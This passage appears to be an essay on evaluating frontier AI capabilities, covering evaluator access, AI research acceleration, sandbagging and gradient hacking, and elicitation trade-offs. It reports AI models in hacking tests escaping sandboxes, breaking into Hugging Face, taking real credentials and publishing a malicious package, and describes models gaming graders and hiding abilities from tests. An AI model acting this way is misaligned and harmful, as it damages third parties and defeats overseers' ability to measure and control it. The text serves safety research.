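In all these cases, METR at least knew which model it was testing. A dispute in June 2026 concerned undisclosed limits on Claude Fable 5 for AI development tasks. Outside testers who saw the model fail at these tasks could not tell whether it lacked the ability or a safeguard had blocked it.

Suppose a tester gives such a model 100 AI development tasks and it solves 40. If the model openly refuses 30 of the others, the tester can set those aside and report that it solved 40 of the 70 it attempted. If a hidden limit makes it give weak answers to the same 30, the tester will report 40 per cent and treat that as the model's ability. Better prompts and more attempts may not raise the score, which the tester could mistake for evidence that the model can do no better. The error matters most for AI development, because the developer's own staff may use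 the model without the limit.

Developers can reduce this problem by disclosing what their safeguards block. In its system card for Fable 5.1, Anthropic warned that the model's cybersecurity safeguards would still stop some harmless work, though less often than Fable 5's had at launch, and noted that users at every access level could now use the model to look for vulnerabilities in source code. A tester who reads this knows to expect some cybersecurity failures caused by the safeguards rather than by a lack of ability, but can only find out how many by running the test again without the safeguards.

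### The access that evaluators need

An outside evaluator needs more than the public product to separate inability from the other causes of a low score. A helpful-only version of the model removes refusals. Raw reasoning, rather than an edited summary, can show that the model gave up early, found the answer key or recognised the test. Evaluators also need permission to train the model, because the experiments with password-locked models showed that training on a single demonstration sometimes recovers an ability that no prompt brings out. They need results from before and after the developer adds safeguards to see how much the developer is relying on them.

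METR received only part of this in 2026. The table gives the access it described for four models.

| Model | Access to the model | Information from the company |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | API | A small amount about its capabilities |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | API, with raw reasoning and a "railfree" version | Answers to a questionnaire, benchmark scores, a guide to the scaffold |
| Mythos 5.1 | API, with visible reasoning, for 10 business days | Scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire, an interview with one employee |
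| Mythos 5.2 | API | Answers to a questionnaire, an interview with a researcher |

An API lets an outsider's software use a model that stays on the company's servers. OpenAI gave METR the most useful access of the four, because METR could use both the final and "railfree" versions of Sol and read what the model wrote while it worked. METR does not list permission to train either Sol or Mythos 5.

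Information from the companies often mattered more than METR's own tests. METR (2026) based its assessment of Mythos 5.1 primarily on what Anthropic told it and on trends in earlier models, and ran a small number of tasks as a supplement. For Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) used five tasks and had 10 business days, about half the month it had once hoped a full elicitation would take. It asked whether the model would dramatically accelerate AI research at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. In November, METR (2026) published its view that Mythos 5.2 was substantially better than Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable answers, but probably couldn't fully automate AI research.

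The companies also had some control over what METR published. OpenAI's legal and communications teams had to approve the report on Sol. METR says that it changed no conclusions because of this review, and that both sides understood it as a check for confidential information. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that depended on such information, so METR warned readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic could review and edit the summaries for Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2, and METR approved the final texts.

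### Evidence from inside companies

When a test can't give an upper bound on a model's ability, evaluators can look at what the model does for the people who use it most, the developer's own staff. If AI were close to automating AI research, a company that used it for research should be improving its models faster. An outsider can look for that speedup without writing a task too hard for the model.

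The quality of such evidence varies. Anthropic supported part of its February 2026 risk report with a survey of how its staff used a model. In a review published in May, METR (2026) found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. The survey was small, its questions were too coarse and poorly framed, and earlier research by METR had shown that people answer such questions unreliably. METR also objected that Anthropic had overlooked that AI might speed up research substantially before it could automate all of it.

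Later that month, METR published its Frontier Risk Report, for which it had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), it also saw confidential information about how the companies used them. Its later work at Anthropic was much more extensive. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked there from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free tokens, which METR mostly used for data analysis.

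METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The main public evidence was Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index, on which scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was only 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 per cent of the current acceleration.

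In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) notes that recent internal models raised the estimate from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who looked only at public models could argue that the pace had hardly changed apart from a single jump. This is a reason for caution about safety assessments that rely on past trends. In November 2025, METR had assessed OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max largely by extrapolating past improvement, and its conclusions about the next six months assumed no break in the trend. Similar reasoning supported its judgements on Mythos 5 and Sol. If models improve twice as fast as before, an evaluator who relies on the old trend will be reassured for too long, and the data that would reveal the change may be confidential.

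Readers can't check METR's conclusion against most of the evidence it found most informative, because Anthropic redacted that evidence from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), with the aim of "removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and disclose which of them depended on redacted material. It adds that much of this material could plausibly be read in several ways, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret it. An outside expert who saw the full evidence might therefore reach a different figure.

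Access did reveal one discrepancy, between the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, which Brinsa (2026) compares in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic stated that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, although it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. The public statement was compatible with Anthropic's best estimate but omitted how close that estimate was to two.

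METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but also found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only a test score and the public report would have had little reason to suspect that the models had crossed that threshold.

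Even unredacted evidence from inside a company has limits. It shows what staff have gotten out of the models so far, so, like an elicited score, it is a lower bound on what they could get with better methods. It also comes late, because a company's research has to speed up before anyone can measure the acceleration. Developers have this evidence for AI research because they use their models for that work every day. They don't use them to build weapons, so they have no comparable record for the biological risks that their thresholds also cover.

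An experiment can supply some of the missing evidence. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours of working time to make a training program run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant either Claude Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 took about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, so they worked 1.8 times as fast. The evaluators didn't need a task that the model would fail, because they compared how quickly people progressed. But the pilot covered only one task, and it can't show how much faster people worked with either model than they would have alone, because everyone used one. Any safeguard that held Fable 5 back on AI development would also have led the pilot to understate its advantage.

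## Should evaluators try to draw out everything?

Evaluators can elicit an ability thoroughly only if they have thought to test for it. They also have to divide limited time among open-ended exploration, tests for deception, and tests for known threats such as hacking.

### Abilities nobody thought to test

The case for breadth starts with GPT-4's base model, the version before OpenAI trained it as a chat assistant, which surprised users by sometimes identifying the author of a text. A base model continues whatever text it receives. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, tried to use it as a writing assistant by simulating a conversation about his draft, and the simulated helper repeatedly insisted that Drexler had written it. A fairly well-known programmer gave the model two paragraphs of an unpublished blog post, and after about two rounds it produced a link to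 her drafts that contained her name.

Standard tests are poorly suited to finding a model's ability to identify who wrote a text. They usually give a specific task to a chat model, which developers have trained to avoid bold guesses because wrong ones look made up. Base models don't have this training, and working out who wrote a text helps them predict the next word. Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, thinks chat models keep much of the ability but often fall back on famous names. When given one of Gwern's texts, ChatGPT-4 mostly listed well-known researchers who write nothing like Gwern.

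A model that can identify authors could help with phishing, in which an attacker tricks someone into giving up a password or money. It could recognise the target's writing style on an anonymous account and use what it learns there to win the target's trust. Evaluators would probably test whether a model can build a fake website or invent a convincing identity, but they might overlook author identification because it doesn't sound dangerous. They could easily test for it once they had thought of it.

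Breadth matters even more for forecasting. A later model may carry out a step of an attack by a method that today's models can barely use. If someone has already noticed today's models attempting it, evaluators can build a test and track the ability as it improves. Advocates of exploration compare it to Jane Goodall's years of recording the behaviour of wild chimpanzees. Controlled experiments would probably have led to the same discoveries eventually, but AI models are improving so quickly that a late discovery may be of little use.

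Exploration can suggest that a model has an ability, but it doesn't measure that ability. The two stories don't show how often the model named the wrong person, and Drexler's style may be unusually easy to recognise because he has published so much. To test the ability, an evaluator could give the model unpublished texts by 200 people and ask it who wrote each one. If it correctly named 40 of the authors, many of them obscure, the ability would be worth tracking. If it named only two, both famous, the stories would look more like lucky guesses.

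### The case for a short list

A common reply is that evaluators should spend a limited budget on abilities that could cause serious harm. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (2023) takes this approach, covering only extreme risks from general-purpose models. Ngo (2024), in *Twitter thread on AI safety evals*, worries that people often build tests just because they feel they must do something. He asks whether researchers can measure the ability rigorously, whether the test is informative over a wide range of ability, whether the ability is clearly worrying, and whether the result would lead to a useful response. He often sees proposals that fail all four criteria.

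Author identification does fairly well on the first two, since evaluators can count correct names and use harder texts as models improve. It does worse on the last, because a developer that learned its model could identify 20 per cent of anonymous authors might not know which safeguard to add.

A list of worrying abilities also goes out of date. In 2024, Ngo counted hacking and deception as clearly worrying, but not automated AI research. He thought that it alarmed only people who already believed AI threatened human survival. By 2026, the largest developers had capability thresholds for automated AI research.

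How a team should divide its time depends on how much it would learn from the last week of work on each threat. Suppose a team has 20 weeks and four known threats. If it spends five weeks on each, it will usually learn less in the fifth week than in the first, because it will already have fixed the obvious problems. Taking half a week from each threat would free two weeks to look for unknown threats, and the team would learn only slightly less about the known ones. Exploring for ten weeks would be much harder to justify, because the team would have to leave known threats half tested to search for threats that may not exist.

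Users also explore a model for free once it is public. If the developer hasn't published the weights and can still respond to what users find, it can reasonably explore less before release.

### Why deception might come first

Some researchers would put deception ahead of both hacking and exploration. *The limits of black box evaluations* describes a model that uses its full ability except on inputs it recognises as part of a test. Evaluators who see only its test answers can't distinguish it from a model without the ability. If a model might work this way, any low score might understate its ability.

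In *When can we trust model evaluations?* (2023), AI alignment researcher Evan Hubinger sets out what evaluators must assume before they can trust a result. He calls tests of propensity "alignment evaluations". The table lists his four kinds of evaluation.

| Method | Assumption it needs | What it can measure |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model without further training | The model isn't gaming the test | Capability or alignment |
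| Train it on the task by reinforcement learning, then test it | No exploration hacking | Mainly capability |
| Train it on worked examples drawn at random from the same pool as the test | No gradient hacking | Capability |
| Study how the model works internally | Not yet known | Possibly alignment |

In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying the action that would succeed, so reinforcement learning has nothing to reward. In gradient hacking, a model influences how training changes it. For example, it might commit to failing the task if it notices that training has altered its goal, so that altering the goal would worsen its performance. Hubinger thinks gradient hacking would require such detailed knowledge of the model's own training that evaluators can probably trust the third method until models are well beyond human ability. He makes exceptions for models that can edit their own weights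 or keep a record of their commitments.

He doesn't expect the first method to work for advanced models, because a model can look for evidence that evaluators can't fake. In an example from the researcher Paul Christiano, a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody is known to have factored. The model can check the factors by multiplying them, but evaluators can't produce them to trigger the bad behavior during a test. One reader asked why telling a test from real use should always be easier than faking real use, and the example doesn't prove that it is. A model that waited for such strong evidence would also behave well in nearly all ordinary use.

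Another reader objected to ranking worked examples above reinforcement learning, which can find methods that no expert would demonstrate. In the video game Q*bert, reinforcement learning might find a bug that earns three million points without an expert's skills. Hubinger agreed, saying that doing a task the way people do it and doing it by any method are different capabilities. An evaluator worried about hacking should care about both, since an attack is no less harmful when its method is unusual.

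Hubinger's argument gives less support to testing for deception first than it may seem to. In the simple scheme he offers as an illustration, developers start with capability evaluations and may train the next model if these predict that it couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. They need alignment evaluations only if it could. He also thinks the dependable methods, those that use training, mostly measure capability. Starting with deception would therefore mean starting with the least reliable tests, and the blue team's poor results in the auditing game suggest that these are still unreliable.

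He wrote in 2023 that good alignment evaluations weren't yet urgent, because most models couldn't cause a catastrophe. A developer that can't rule out Critical cyber capabilities can no longer safely make that assumption, so by his reasoning it now needs both kinds of evaluation.

In a forum debate about developers' safety frameworks, one participant argued that evaluators can be badly wrong about a model that deceives nobody. A model might follow a harmless rule of thumb while its influence is small, but search widely for better ways to reach its target once it controls enough resources. If it never had those resources in training or testing, everyone would see only the harmless rule. The model wouldn't be hiding anything, so even a perfect lie detector wouldn't reveal the problem.

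The other participant was more confident that people could think of the right tests. They argued that a model with general intelligence could probably work out how to deceive people and break into computers, and that those are obvious things to test. The first replied that evaluators would look for mechanisms that make sense to them and miss equivalent ones that don't. Neither had evidence to settle it, but the exchange shows that a clean result on deception can't replace the other tests.

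### Four invented models

Misuse is a simpler objection, because a model can help a criminal break into a hospital's computers and be honest about what it did. Suppose a developer has four models. Two can carry out a serious cyberattack and two cannot, and one model in each pair is deceptive. The deceptive models sandbag when they can and sometimes lie about their work. The table shows the results of each kind of test if it works as intended.

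| Model | Hacking test, plain prompt | Hacking test after effective training | Deception test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capable and honest | Over the threshold | Over the threshold | No deception |
| Capable and deceptive | Under the threshold | Over the threshold | Deception |
| Not capable and honest | Under the threshold | Under the threshold | No deception |
| Not capable and deceptive | Under the threshold | Under the threshold | Deception |

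A capable model passes the plain-prompt test if it is deceptive and the deception test if it is honest. Effective training reveals the capability in both cases, but it doesn't distinguish the two models, which need different safeguards. The developer could protect against misuse of the honest model by restricting who can use it. With the deceptive model, the developer would also have to protect itself, for example by checking any code the model writes for the developer's systems.

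The deceptive model that can't carry out an attack passes both hacking tests, and that result is correct for hacking. But the model could falsify the results of safety research. If the developer trains a stronger model in the same way, that model may be both capable and deceptive.

If a developer could afford only one cheap test, its choice would depend on how common deception is and how much harm deceptive models might do. Suppose 20 of every 100 dangerously capable models sandbag. A plain-prompt test that catches all the honest models would miss those 20, while a deception test that catches every sandbagger would miss the other 80. The deception test would miss fewer models only if more than half were deceptive. But if the developer expected more than four times as much harm from an undetected deceptive model as from an undetected honest one, missing the 20 would do more expected harm than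 missing the 80. People who fear that a deceptive model could take control from its developers think the ratio of harms is far higher than four, which explains much of the disagreement about priorities.

### Alfour's dilemma

*We are likely in an AI overhang, and this is bad* (Alfour, 2025) raises a different objection to capability evaluation. Gabriel Alfour, who has studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, argues that developers move on to the next model before they have learned what the current one can do, building up an overhang of unused ability that safety thresholds ignore. He says that evaluators create unwarranted confidence if they fail to find this ability, and that if they succeed, they are doing "public competitive elicitation & amplification work", which helps everyone build stronger systems. He makes this criticism of METR in particular.

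*Improving the safety of AI evals* describes a similar danger of false comfort. A weak evaluation could be worse than none, because a company may deploy a model with fewer precautions if an organisation has certified it as safe. Companies also have a reason to prefer quick, lax tests, which reassure customers more cheaply.

Commenters replied that better scaffolds add less than Alfour supposes. They noted that Claude Opus 4 solved 67 per cent of the tasks in SWE-bench, a test of software repair, with only a command line, and 74 per cent with the better scaffold. They also cited METR's 2024 experiment, in which OpenAI's training of GPT-4 had raised scores far more than METR's improvements to the agent. One commenter concluded that waiting six months for a better-trained model would gain about as much as years of work on scaffolds.

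Another commenter thought the overhang had stayed the same or shrunk since GPT-4, because developers now use reinforcement learning to bring out much of what a model can do. Evaluators could put a rough bound on the rest by assuming that, with better elicitation, a model would do as well on messy real-world work as on the kinds of tasks it was trained for. Very large computing budgets might bring out abilities 6 to 12 months early, but would be too expensive to be practical. The cost would deter most companies more than a government or a well-funded criminal group that needed to succeed only once.

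Alfour was not persuaded, because he thought an hour spent learning to write better prompts still helped a lot. He also thought people could learn little about commercial coding agents from METR's results, since METR doesn't build such agents for a living, and he expected people to know far more in three years about how to use today's models. One of his critics proposed testing this by checking whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's if people used them as well as possible. Researchers could run that experiment on any model whose weights they had kept, and a large improvement in the older models' performance would support Alfour.

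Later evidence shows that the answer varies between tasks. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* concerns a test of whether agents can reproduce scientific results. The researchers had published a score for Claude Opus 4.5 using their own scaffold. Within days, Nicholas Carlini told them that the model did much better with a scaffold using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Correcting some grading errors widened the difference. The researchers confirmed Carlini's results and declared the test solved. They could not have predicted so large a difference from an average gain of a few points on software repair.

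If the small-returns reply is right and better scaffolds add little, then evaluators risk little by either neglecting them or publishing them. If better scaffolds add a lot, both are dangerous, but evaluators can avoid both by using them, sending the developer their methods, and publishing only the score. Outsiders would then find it harder to check the work, but that may be worth accepting to keep a method for hacking or biology unpublished.

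One commenter tentatively made a different criticism, of safety arguments that treat poor elicitation as either harmless or the result of scheming by the model. Elicitation methods will probably fail for sufficiently advanced systems, and they may fail gradually. A model could then perform further and further below its ability without scheming, so a search for scheming would miss the problem. Evaluators who had ruled out sandbagging would still have to show that their methods work on the newest model, for instance by checking whether its score rises when another team tries to elicit its abilities.

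### What fuller elicitation costs

Computing often costs less than staff time. An evaluation with 100 tasks and ten attempts at each costs $10,000 if a run costs $10, as AISI's long hacking attempts did, and $251,000 if a run costs $251, as Epoch AI's 14-hour program-rebuilding run did. Testing five differently trained versions of the model multiplies both figures by five. A large developer can easily pay that, but a small outside group may not be able to, and either would still need people to read the transcripts. One proposal is to spend a fixed amount, such as $1 million and ten years of staff time, and forecast what capabilities ten or a hundred times as much would reveal. A track record would show how far to trust such forecasts, as it would for a safety margin.

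Training a model to behave as dangerously as it can may also create something more dangerous than the model the developer plans to release. Anyone who stole the version of gpt-oss that OpenAI trained for elicitation would have had the results without doing the work. Research on deception has the same problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes deliberately training a model on 80 sets of tasks that it could cheat on. In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems, and gave advice on bioweapons to satisfy a grader. Another language model simulated the results of every command, so nothing real was at risk, but Anthropic now had a model that behaved this way.

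In the summer of 2026, tests of maximum hacking ability caused harm outside the test environment. OpenAI (2026) disclosed on 21 July that its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. To estimate the most the models could do, OpenAI had reduced their refusals and switched off the filters that block dangerous requests. The models found an unknown flaw in the software that separated them from the internet, then went to Hugging Face to look for the test answers.

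Several of the choices that make elicitation more complete contributed to the break-in. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents with a very large allowance for reasoning accounted for most of the activity. They rarely gave up, and were mostly working on tasks that no OpenAI model had solved. OpenAI isolated the main model responsible and delayed some of the company's training runs. The break-in was strong evidence of hacking ability, but the test itself could have provided much of that evidence without harming anyone.

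Anthropic then searched its own records and reported in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to three organisations' systems in six of 141,006 runs. An outside partner's test environment had internet access by mistake, although the prompt said it had none. In four of the runs, the invented target shared its name with a real company's website, and the model took credentials and reached a database holding several hundred rows of real data. In another run, a model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems. The two organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed. Anthropic (2026) later reported a fourth incident, from January, which its first search had missed.

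Six runs in 141,006 is about one in 23,500. In AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) on the Mythos 5 incident, agents went beyond the exercise in 10 of 122 runs, or 8 per cent. The figures aren't directly comparable, because AISI had deliberately allowed open internet access for a single hard exercise, and set-up errors sometimes led agents to believe that no permitted solution existed. Still, the difference suggests that harm depends heavily on how evaluators design a test. AISI admitted that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and did not reconsider soon enough as models became more capable.

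Anthropic paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models and now asks testers to follow stricter rules. By default, a test runs in a sealed environment without internet access, and a monitor stops any run that leaves the permitted area. Prompts must state what the model may not do ("You should not access the internet") instead of describing the environment, because the description can be wrong. Testers should also confirm that each task has a solution.

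These rules can lower a model's score. A real attacker can download tools and look up known flaws, so a test without internet access may underestimate what the model would do for an attacker. Evaluators can partly correct for this by copying the tools and reference material into the sealed environment. Evaluators who use only solvable tasks can still find the limit of a model's ability if a human expert has solved tasks the model can't. If the model outperforms the experts, evaluators will have trouble finding such tasks, and may not know whether a task the model failed was too hard for it or impossible.

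The summer incidents are also relevant to the order in which evaluators run tests. A reader of Hubinger's essay suggested that training a powerful model on a dangerous task may be unsafe until evaluators have checked its alignment. Hubinger replied that it is safe if they have strong reasons to rule out exploration hacking and gradient hacking. The models in the summer incidents didn't need to do either to cause harm. They were trying to succeed at the test, and evaluators had given them a difficult target, few safeguards and, in some cases, an internet connection. Before a test like that, evaluators can run the model in a fully simulated network and see whether it follows its instructions. If it doesn't, they have an easily obtained reason to delay the real test, though good conduct in the simulation wouldn't prove that the real test is safe.
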